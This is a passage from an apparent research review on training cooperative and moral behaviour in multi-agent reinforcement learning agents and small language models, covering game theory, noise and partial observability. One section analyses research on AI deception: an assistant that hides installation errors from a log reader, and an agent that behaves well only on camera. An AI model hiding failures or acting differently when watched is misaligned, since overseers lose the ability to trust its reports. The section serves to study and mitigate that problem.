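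That weight is less extreme than it sounds, since it is equivalent to a weight of 0.99 on the others' payoffs, so the agents were close to maximising only everyone's total payoff. Roesch and colleagues set the weight by hand because calculating the right one was too complex, and their extension of the theory to Markov games covers only two players. They also gave all the agents the same network, which probably makes it harder for one agent to learn to idle while the rest work.

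### How much reward agents would have to share

A moral term gives an agent extra reward invented by the designer. Agents that have different owners and earn real money may have no reason to accept it. Willis and colleagues therefore consider agents that sign a binding agreement to pass on part of their earnings. The researchers look for the largest share each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do.

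In the two-player prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, each player can keep up to three quarters of its own payoff and give the rest to the other without making defection the better choice. At exactly three quarters, cooperating with a cooperator gives an agent ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3, and defecting gives it ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3. If both players share more than a quarter, cooperating is strictly better.

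With more players, the share of its reward that each agent can keep depends on which agents affect each other. If the benefit of cooperating is spread equally over everyone else, each agent can keep 50% in a group of four, 14% in a group of twenty and 3% in a group of a hundred. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, each can keep 75% in a group of any size, as long as the neighbour who benefits gives part of its reward to the agent that cooperated. In a ring where the effect halves with each step of distance, the share falls towards 43% as the group grows, and agents need to give reward only to the neighbours on either side.

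Agents in large groups don't have to care more about each other, despite the fall to 3%. In the group of twenty, an agent keeps 3/22 of its own reward and receives 1/22 of everyone else's, so it values another agent's payoff a third as much as its own, the same ratio as with two players. The share an agent keeps shrinks because its one reward is divided among more agents. A moral term doesn't have this limit, since a designer can add up any number of payoffs without taking reward from anyone.

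The neighbour result is still useful for moral rewards. If an agent's actions affect only a few others, its moral term can leave out everyone else, which removes much of the noise from the reward. The designer can see who affects whom in a matrix game, but would have to estimate it in a gridworld, where the pattern changes as agents move. An agent whose moral term covers only its usual neighbours also has no reason to treat anyone else well.

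Willis and colleagues describe another difficulty with groups, where the best outcome may require some agents to cooperate and others not to. Once a few agents are cleaning a river, for example, the rest do more good by gathering food. In a three-player example, the total payoff is 7 if exactly two cooperate, 6 if all three do, 5 if one does and 0 if nobody does. If every agent has the same sharing rule, all three of the best outcomes can become equilibria, but the rewards don't determine which agent should hold back. To settle this, the agents have to choose one outcome in advance and accept unequal sharing rules, under which each keeps 3/11 of its reward. Giving every agent an identical moral term has the same problem.

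Computing the minimal transfers also quickly becomes impractical as players are added. On a laptop, the calculation took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player. At that rate, 30 players would take more than four years. These times are for a matrix game in which each player chooses once between two moves. Willis and colleagues leave extending their general method to Markov games for later work.

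### Restating a two-player norm for a group

The rule "do not defect against a cooperator" is clear with one partner. In a public-goods game with twenty agents, twelve of the other nineteen might have contributed last time and seven not. The agent's single move affects them all, so it can't avoid defecting against the twelve cooperators without also rewarding the seven defectors. Under a strict reading of the rule, it would have to contribute if even one other agent had.

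The designer could restate the norm as a matter of degree. An agent that keeps its point would then be fined 5 points times the share of the other agents that contributed in the previous round. With w = 1 and r = 2, an agent that considers only the current round would contribute if at least four of the other nineteen had, since the fine (5 × 4/19 ≈ 1.05) exceeds the 0.9 points lost by contributing. If everyone contributes, a weight of 0.2 is enough to keep them contributing, however large the group. But if nobody contributes, the fine is zero, so the rule gives agents no reason to start.

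Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) built agents in *The Imitation Game* that learn a graded form of reciprocity in gridworlds, where no single action counts as cooperating or defecting. Their experiments combined one selfish agent, the innovator, with one or more imitators. Each imitator uses a network to estimate its own future return twice, once from the innovator's current situation and action, and once from the situation alone. The difference measures how much the action helped or harmed the imitator. The imitator adds up these differences over time and earns a reward for being as nice as the innovator has been.

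In five-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, all the agents did better than agents in purely selfish groups. The innovator learned to behave well because the imitators soon copied whatever it did. In Harvest, the group also used the apples more sustainably. The results were weaker in Coins, a two-player game close to the prisoner's dilemma. The imitators did not produce the perfect cooperation that earlier planning-based methods had achieved there. Eccles and colleagues suspect that their agents' reciprocity was not clear enough for the partner to learn from.

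The five-player result depends on a favourable arrangement in which the other four agents all responded to a single innovator, so a good deed by the innovator brought four in return. With several selfish agents behaving differently, an imitator would again have to decide whose behaviour to match, and each selfish agent would get a weaker response to its own conduct.

### Sixteen agents with mixed moralities

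The other way to preserve the norm in a large group is to have agents interact only in pairs. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, did this with sixteen agents. In each episode, every agent looks at the others' last moves, picks a partner and plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with it. The agents learn both whom to choose and how to play.

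The researchers used nine types of agent. Four had the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness rewards from the earlier two-player experiments, four had the opposites of these rewards, and one was selfish. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent gets a bonus for every defection. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

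Cooperation ended highest, at about 70%, where most agents were utilitarian or kind, which is good given that every population included four antisocial agents and a selfish one. With a deontological majority, cooperation was about 60%. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time, but the overall rate was lower because they mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which defected against them.

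The deontological agents preferred defectors as partners because their norm penalises defecting only against an agent that recently cooperated. All the agents made occasional random moves while learning, so even a reliably cooperative one sometimes defected by accident. By choosing a defector, a deontological agent could avoid breaking the norm even then. As a result, the deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type, and the agents that exploited them did especially well.

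The norm and the size of the penalty were the same as in the two-player experiments, but the agents could now satisfy the norm in a new way. Having more agents made this possible only by giving them a choice of partners, and the antisocial types were also new, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of group size. A designer could try to close the loophole by leaving the moral reward out of partner selection or by adding a reward for choosing cooperators.

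Letting agents choose their partners can also encourage cooperation. Tennant and colleagues report that it led a population of purely selfish agents to cooperate in earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues, because cooperators were more attractive partners. The effect was weaker in the mixed populations, where selfish agents mostly defected. The main exception was the population with an equality-minded majority, where the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which cooperated about as often. That can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time no matter what the agent does. The equality agents must also have treated cooperators better, either in the game or when choosing partners.

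Tennant and colleagues' sixteen agents are a large group for this kind of research. The larger gathering game had five, as did Eccles and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and the games in the original Melting Pot suite have at most sixteen players. Other researchers may have trained larger groups on moral rewards. But group size is a poor measure of how hard the problem was, because each of the sixteen agents only ever had to deal with the consequences of a two-player game. The five agents in the gathering game shared one board and one donation box, which is closer to what a deployed agent would face.

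The sixteen-agent design also limits policy transfer. The network that plays the game needs only the partner's last move, so it could run in a population of any size. The network that chooses partners takes in the last moves of exactly fifteen other agents, so it would have to be redesigned and retrained for a group of fifty. The deontological agents went wrong in this partner-choosing part of the policy.

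## Imperfect information

Even in a small group of familiar partners, good behaviour can fail because someone lacks information. The agent may not see the facts its duty depends on, the designer may be unable to compute the moral term in the reward, or the person who rates the agent may not see what it did. Better sensors on the agent would solve only the first problem.

On the apple board, a moral weight w just above 1 was enough to make the strong agent give when it could see that its neighbour was hungry. If it can't tell, and a quarter of its neighbours are hungry, a gift earns an average moral reward of w/4, so w has to exceed 4. Above that weight, the agent gives to everyone, and three in four apples go to neighbours who don't need them.

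### When agents misread each other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for defecting against a recent cooperator favours tit-for-tat if the agent also earns the game payoff. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents play each other, and each misreads the other's last move with a small probability e. As before, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0.

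Agents A and B both start by cooperating, and each then copies the other's last move. Eventually A mistakes a cooperative move for a defection and retaliates. B then copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they take turns defecting until one of them misreads another move. That second error is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

A's move in any round is a copy of B's previous move, which was a copy of A's move before that, and so on back to the start. Each copy comes out wrong with probability e, and A cooperates if the number of wrong copies is even. After t rounds, the probability of that is

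p(t) = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t

which approaches ½ however small e is. B's move comes from a separate chain of copies, so the two moves are independent and all four outcomes become equally likely. The average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2, which is what the agents would get by tossing coins. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the same average for players who read each other correctly but sometimes make the wrong move.

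*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) concludes that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. That is true of very long games, but the decline takes time. Over the first 100 rounds, the average payoff is 2.43 if the agents misread 1% of moves and 2.91 if they misread 0.1%.

The moral penalty stays small even though cooperation has collapsed. In the long run the partner cooperates half the time, and the agent misreads that cooperation with probability e, so it defects against a recent cooperator in only e/2 of rounds. With e at 1%, that is one round in 200, although the agent defects in half of all rounds. The agent never breaks the norm according to its own observations. At 5 points per breach, the average penalty is 0.025 points a round, so a designer who tracked only the moral return would see almost perfect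 conduct from a pair that had lost half the benefit of cooperating.

### What forgiveness costs

More forgiving strategies avoid most of this loss. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with probability q = 1/3. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. The table gives long-run results when agents misread 1% of moves.

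| Strategy | Payoff per round with its own kind | Norm breaches per 1,000 rounds | Payoff per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.96 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.94 | 19 | 0.50 |

Win-stay, lose-shift breaks the norm about four times as often as tit-for-tat, yet earns nearly one point more per round. After a misreading, the agent that misread the move defects twice, its partner defects once, and then both return to cooperation. This recovery involves two breaches of the norm. A tit-for-tat agent commits only one breach after a misreading, but the retaliation continues. A moral reward that only counts breaches would therefore favour tit-for-tat, the worse of the two strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift also has a moral defect. If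 it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 4 points and keeps defecting until it misreads another move.

A partner that defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats, even though that strategy looks best in the table and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as resistant to exploitation. Such a partner almost never triggers retaliation, and it averages 3.5 points while leaving the agent with 1.5. Against generous tit-for-tat, the same partner would get only about 2.5, less than it would earn by cooperating throughout.

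How generous can an agent afford to be? With these payoffs, a player who defects gains 1 point now. In the next round it loses 3 points times the resulting drop in the chance that the agent cooperates, which is (1 − 2e)(1 − q). Defecting doesn't pay as long as

q ≤ 1 − 1/(3(1 − 2e))

or about 0.66 when e is 1%. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* derives a limit of the same form for players who take turns. Molander argues that some unconditional generosity need not expose a player to exploitation, and the formula supports this for partners who respond to incentives. A partner that always defects is another matter. It gets about 2 points a round from the generous agent, compared with about 1 from tit-for-tat.

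The best way to correct errors also depends on the order of play. Win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects them when players take turns. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports the total payoff to a player matched with another using the same strategy: 106.5 for win-stay, lose-shift, 104.5 for tit-for-tat, 174.8 for a strategy that retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, and 190.0 for unconditional cooperation. Agents in a gridworld neither move in rounds nor take strict turns, so a method that works in one matrix game may not work there.

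Training with noise helps somewhat. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which every move had a 5% chance of flipping. A neural network trained with this noise averaged 2.53 points per turn. Its counterpart trained without noise still worked, averaging 2.41. A strategy designed to account for noise beat both, with 2.57. None of these strategies had a moral reward, so the comparison only covers skill under noise.

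### Judging a partner by results

Sometimes an agent can't see its partner's moves at all. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduces agents for this case and tests them in a gridworld called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a 5×5 grid, and neither can see the other side. Young fish appear on both sides and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other agent.

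Peysakhovich and Lerer trained a cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards and a selfish policy on each agent's own. The finished agent uses the cooperative policy when its total reward so far is above a threshold and the selfish policy when it is below. The threshold is set between the reward the agent would expect with a cooperative partner and the reward it would expect with a selfish one. In Fishery, these agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that the rule works in the long run if average rewards settle to a rate that doesn't depend on the starting state.

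An agent that judges its partner by results can, in the short run, mistake luck for the partner's behaviour. In a version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and its partner loses 2, so cooperating means not trying to score. The researchers then replaced the 2-point loss with a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which keeps the average loss the same. They compared the agent that judges by results with one that judges each move by its expected effects.

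| Game and agent | Agent's loss to a defector, compared with defecting itself | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost, judging by results | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Risky cost, judging by results | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky cost, judging by expected effects | 3.1 | 2.5 |

With the risky cost, a partner did better by defecting against the agent that judged by results, because the game often ended before the damage showed. Judging by results is also unfair to a partner who meant well and had bad luck. Judging by moves instead requires the agent to see what its partner does and estimate the effects accurately, but it lacks that information in Fishery.

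### What the designer has to know

A designer who trains agents in a simulator can compute the moral term exactly, even if each agent sees only a 9×9 area, as in the larger gathering game. Computing it becomes difficult if the designer wants to train without a simulator or have the agent keep learning after release. A frozen policy runs without the moral term, so this problem affects method transfer but not policy transfer.

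The moral terms differ greatly in the information they need at each step:

| Moral term | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Payoffs of everyone affected, on a common scale |
| Equality | The same payoffs |
| Do not defect against a recent cooperator | The agent's move and one remembered move by its partner |
| Kindness | The agent's own move |
| Donation rule in the gathering game | The agent's own action and stock of apples |

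Norm-based terms take much less computation in a matrix game, where the moves are already labelled. In other settings, the designer may have to look at an action's consequences to classify it, which removes much of this advantage.

Errors also affect the terms differently. If the designer measures everyone's payoffs with random errors that average zero, the errors in a total tend to cancel out over many steps. The error from leaving people out doesn't cancel out, because an action that gives 2 points to someone the designer can measure and takes 5 from someone the designer can't will count as a good deed every time.

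For the cooperation norm, suppose the agent sees its partner's last move correctly, but the program that assigns fines misreads it with probability e. Defecting gains the agent 1 point in the current round. The average fine for defecting is 5w(1 − e) if the partner really cooperated and 5we if it really defected. With a weight of w = 1 and e = 3%, the fines are 4.85 and 0.15, so the agent still plays tit-for-tat. With w = 10, they are 48.5 and 1.5, so the agent does better to cooperate even with a defector, and a designer who chose this larger weight to be safe would have trained an agent that anyone can exploit.

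### When agents don't know whether their interests conflict

Sometimes agents don't know what kind of game they are playing. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents that couldn't be sure whether they were in a social dilemma. Two agents, drawn from a population of ten, play a public-goods game with 4 coins each and a multiplier f. If f is below 1, contributing wastes coins. If f is between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma, and if f is above 2, contributing is best even for a selfish agent.

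During training, f varied between 0.5 and 3.5, and each pair played 200 rounds. In the uncertain condition, the agents saw f with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, which is large given that f's range was only 3. The researchers then tried two ways to help the agents cooperate.

The first was a reputation that the agent's partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with a partner of good reputation or defecting against one of bad reputation. The second was an intrinsic reward, the payoff the agent would expect from playing against itself. It made up 90% of the total reward, and the real payoff made up the other 10%. The table shows how often agents cooperated, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is a benchmark calculated for a selfish agent that makes the best use of a single noisy reading. Since f averages 2 in training, that agent contributes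 whenever the reading is above 2.

| True f | No noise | Noise | Noise, reputation | Noise, intrinsic reward | Noise, both | Selfish benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 77% |

Noise sharply reduced cooperation where cooperating would have helped, and both aids restored part of it. With noise alone, the agents contributed much less than a selfish agent with the same information should have. Either aid brought them close to that selfish benchmark, so the aids may mainly have corrected excessive caution. They also raised cooperation at f = 0.5, where every contributed coin loses half its value.

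The fall from 78% to 16% in the dilemma probably overstates the damage from noise too, because selfish agents that know f is 1.5 should defect anyway. Simpler agents that stored their values in a table did defect. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural-network agents cooperated because their algorithm doesn't reliably reach the equilibrium, or because habits from the more cooperative games carried over.

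The rule for updating reputations applies only when the true f is at least 1, so whoever keeps the reputations has to know this value, which the agents observe only with noise. The intrinsic reward uses only the agent's own noisy observation, so it is easier to compute outside a simulator.

The researchers also added fixed agents that follow the reputation rule. When these made up half the population, cooperation rose to 64% at f = 1.5, but also to 34% at f = 0.5. Adding the intrinsic reward changed the figures to 71% and 15%, so the agents distinguished between the games better with both additions.

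The agents were uncertain about f partly because they were designed without memory of past payoffs. Their payoffs depended on the true f, so an agent that contributed once and remembered the result could have worked out f for the remaining rounds. The same noise might reduce cooperation far less among agents with that memory.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the behaviour

For realistic tasks, designers often can't write the reward as a formula, so they ask people to judge the agent's behaviour instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the model's scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of what the agent did.

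Their main example is an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 4 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. The log shows every success. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt.

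| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value to the person reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −3p |
| Try and leave errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Try and hide errors | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5p |

Hiding errors looks best whenever p is below two thirds, so the person would have to be very suspicious of empty logs to avoid training the assistant to hide its failures.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The person overestimates the agent more than before, and the agent's apparent return rises. They also define overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the person stops underestimating it. For example, an assistant may fill the log with unwanted detail to convince a sceptical reader that an installation succeeded.

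If training leads to a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must have a larger average overestimate of its return, or a smaller average underestimate, than a policy that is best but doesn't look it. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so this difference must be larger for it.

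The theorem assumes that the true state fully determines what the person sees. The result about what training favours also assumes unlimited comparisons and a person who usually chooses the behaviour with the higher expected value, making fewer errors as the difference in value grows. Real people are less consistent, which the researchers don't expect to help. The theorem doesn't show how often partial views lead training to a bad policy. The experiments used simulated people and two tiny installation tasks, where the agent's behaviour matched the predicted thresholds almost everywhere.

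A moral term based on human ratings would create the same incentive. If people rated the gathering agents using a camera above the donation box, an agent could donate on camera, take the last apples near a weaker agent off camera, and still get a good rating.

One remedy is to make the learning algorithm account for what the person couldn't see. In four test cases, Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm an exact model of the person's beliefs. It found the best policy in three cases and the standard method in none, although they attribute one of the three successes to luck. More feedback would not fix the remaining failure. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the person's choices can't show how they would value each outcome. A reward model could then give a higher reward to suppressing errors and still fit every choice the person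 made.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler version for cases where the only problem is that the person sees just part of the agent's behaviour. The reward model trains only on what the person saw, then scores the agent's full behaviour. This might work for hidden errors, since the model could learn from visible ones that errors are bad. It seems less promising for harms that no one ever sees.

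Even a person who sees the whole interaction may give misleading feedback. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes a restricted view from misprediction, where a person misjudges what will happen afterwards. A customer may read every word of a shop assistant's advice and rate it highly before discovering that the product is useless. *RLHS* proposes collecting feedback after simulating the later consequences, which relies on the simulation being accurate.

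*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the problem as a comparison between what a policy gains from the evaluator's error and what it loses in true return. A worse policy can win only if the gain is larger. In the installation example, hiding errors loses half a point of true value and gains 1.5(1 − p) from the evaluator's error, which again gives the threshold of two thirds. A designer can therefore rely on an evaluator with an imperfect view if it keeps the gain from deception below the loss in true return.

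### How hard the planning problem is

Limited views also make good joint behaviour harder to compute. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that share one reward but each see only their own observations. Finding the best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The worst-case time probably grows doubly exponentially. The corresponding problem for one agent that sees everything can be solved in polynomial time.

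A plan has to specify an action for every history of observations an agent might have. If an agent receives one of two observations at each of ten steps, it can have 2,046 different histories, and with two actions there are 2^2046 possible plans for that agent. An agent acting alone can avoid much of this by summarising its history as one estimate of the current state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that several agents generally have no such summary, because each one's best action also depends on what the others have seen.

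This result applies to the hardest cases and to exactly optimal plans, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete when agents jointly see the full state and don't affect each other's movements or observations. If they also share a single goal and every action carries the same penalty, it can be solved in polynomial time. Social dilemmas rarely meet these conditions because they arise from agents affecting each other.

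A designer may still be satisfied with a plan that is good but not optimal. The agents in the larger gathering game kept everyone alive despite their limited view, although nobody showed that their policies were optimal. The hardness result is a stronger objection to methods meant to provide a guarantee. Exact ethical embedding starts from an optimal reference policy, which may be infeasible to compute under partial observability, even for a small group.

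## Language models trained on moral rewards in small games

Many of the agents described so far couldn't even have run in a different game. A language model trained in one game can at least run in another, because it reads and writes text and so can respond to any situation described in words.

There is some reason to hope that a language model trained on moral rewards in small games would also behave well in realistic settings. Before this training, the model has learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which teaches it how words relate. For example, "share" and "take turns" appear in similar contexts, as do "cheat" and "steal". A gridworld agent rewarded for giving away an apple changes what it does in a few positions on one board, while a pretrained model given the same reward might change its response to whatever it associates with giving. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*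 (Tennant et al.) suggests that pairing text with rewards could alter meanings inside the model, so that training in one environment teaches a general principle.

### Four rewards for one small model

The researchers tried this on Gemma2-2b-it, a small open Google model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training on a narrow task, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. Each prompt contained the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1), both players' last moves and a request for the next move. The researchers labelled cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2" and never named the game, to keep the model from repeating something it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

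The table shows the four rewards and what the model learned from each when its partner played tit-for-tat.

| Reward | What the model earned each round | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff | Defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Almost never defect against a recent cooperator, and prefer cooperation in general |
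| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Its own payoff, minus 3 for each breach of the norm | Cooperate about half the time, but avoid defecting against a recent cooperator |

The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two action names. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds each, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds for every reward. Training two models against each other gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards. A model trained for 500 episodes on the game payoff and then 500 on a moral reward partly unlearned its selfish play, and in later tests it behaved much like models trained on the moral reward throughout.

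The combined reward again favours tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random moves cooperate half the time on average, about as often as the model did.

The wording of the prompts makes the moral results harder to interpret. Every prompt asked which action would achieve the highest score in points, even for models that lost reward by pursuing points. A model could therefore earn the moral reward by learning to disregard that question rather than by learning to treat its partner well.

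### Moral regret in four new games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on the prisoner's dilemma and four other two-player games. The partner moved at random, and the actions had new names, "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward possible in a game minus the moral reward the model received. For example, if the highest possible total payoff is 6 and the players get 5, utilitarian regret is 1.

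The next table gives the total payoff for each outcome. The last two columns show the average total when a model always makes the same move and its partner cooperates half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
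| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The model trained on the deontological reward rarely defected against a recent cooperator in any of the games. It mostly defected after its partner had defected, so it was responding to the partner's last move. But the norm doesn't depend on payoffs, so a model that ignored the payoff table would have done equally well in all five games. Changing the payoffs therefore didn't really test whether the norm carried over. The utilitarian model had equally low deontological regret because a model that always cooperates never breaks the norm.

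The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game or its partner's last move. In three of the four new games, no other policy would have produced a higher average total against a random partner, so those games can't show whether the model took the total into account. In the fourth, Defective Coordination, the model's cooperation brought an average total of about 1, when defecting would have brought 4. A model that had learned to value total welfare and could read the payoff table would have defected.

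Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on a game in which mutual cooperation is best biased the model towards cooperating, whatever its moral goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" and "maximise the total" earn the same reward, and this kind of ambiguity leads to goal misgeneralisation. They also consider that the model may have been unable to use the partner's previous move.

The differences in regret between games probably don't show that the models adapted to each game. The researchers found that the models generally did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games. The utilitarian model would produce this pattern if it always cooperated, because always cooperating would reach 90% of the highest possible total in Chicken, 83% in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 13% in Defective Coordination.

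### Did the model learn what the actions meant?

In one of several further tests that changed the prompt but not the game, Tennant and colleagues returned to the action names used in training but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish model then appeared very moral, and the morally trained models appeared less moral. The researchers explain that the selfish model kept choosing the name it had learned. A model that worked out its choice from the payoffs would have switched names. The training had therefore tied the behaviour to particular words, at least when those words were present.

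With the new names, the models' choices seem to have depended on the position of the actions in the table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When the researchers reversed both, the selfish models cooperated as often as they had previously defected, and more often than the moral models, even though the payoffs of each action hadn't changed.

The models also behaved similarly when there were no payoffs. The first prompt only gave the model a choice between "action3" and "action4", the second added that it was playing a game with another agent, and the third also included the other agent's last move. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the models named one of the two actions over 80% of the time, and the deontological model strongly favoured "action3". If the other agent had last played "action3", the deontological and utilitarian models tended to play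 it too, while the selfish model tended to play "action4".

Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may have extended its learned values to anything described as a game, or may have learned to pick the lower-numbered action. The second explanation seems more likely for the preference for "action3", because the actions in these prompts have no consequences, so neither is cooperative. The preference therefore isn't evidence that the model learned a general value.

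The most informative prompt described two people sharing a flat. The model could clean ("action3") or wait for its flatmate to do it ("action4"). The prompt had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but used everyday words and no numbers. The models' choices were close to random, although those with moral training still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish one towards waiting. When a prompt instead gave the original payoffs in sentences, the models behaved much as they had when the payoffs were in a table.

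So the trained behaviour was weaker when ordinary language replaced the numbers, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from pretraining. The neutral action names may be partly responsible. They kept the model from reciting a memorised answer, but they also gave it nothing to connect with sharing or fairness. The experiment shows that a moral reward can teach a small model a habit that looks moral, but not whether training in more meaningful words would teach it a value.

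Writing the reward for such training is harder because interactions in a flat don't come with a payoff table. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) acknowledge that hand-written moral rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users. They propose combining these rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences, so that a model follows a fixed set of explicit values and also respects its users' moral views.

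### Training on moral stories instead

*MoralReason* instead trains on short moral dilemmas written in plain language. It argues that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game, and the results above support this, since only one of the four test games required a utilitarian agent to do anything new. It also criticises them for rewarding only the model's choice and not its reasoning.

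The dilemmas come from an existing collection. In one, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to label which option a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would each choose in 680 such cases. They kept the 171 cases where the three disagreed, and used 119 for training and another 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for each moral theory.

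The reward was +3 for the option that fitted the theory, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. The model also earned 0.3 points for each word associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Because the right option was worth 4 points more than the wrong one, this bonus couldn't make up for a wrong choice.

On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and never improved. The researchers calculate how well the choices match each theory and then apply a softmax, which can turn moderate differences into large ones, so the scores are not shares of correct answers. For instance, with a softmax temperature of 0.1, a model that matched one theory in 70% of cases and the other two in 40% each would score 0.91 on the first.

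*MoralReason* has a similar problem by the standard it applies to Tennant and colleagues. Its test stories vary much more in subject than five payoff tables do, but they come from the same collection as the training stories, with the same two-option format and the same labeller. The paper also reports each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through and then fell, and a designer without the test answers would not have known to stop at that point. This matters less for the utilitarian model, whose best score came at the end.

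The order of the options is a more serious concern. The first-listed option was the deontological choice in 74.7% of cases and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%. If these percentages cover all 680 cases, the gap is about 110 cases, all of which must be among the 171 where the theories disagree. The deontological choice therefore came first, and the utilitarian choice second, in at least 64% of those 171. Unless the prompts shuffled the options, a model could have matched the utilitarian labels in most of these cases by always choosing the second option, without any moral reasoning, and the softmax would have exaggerated the match.

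Repeating the test with the options in reverse order would show how much of the improvement came from their position. Even a good result would be stronger evidence of moral judgement than of conduct, because the dilemmas have no partner who responds and no second round.

### Preferences from economics

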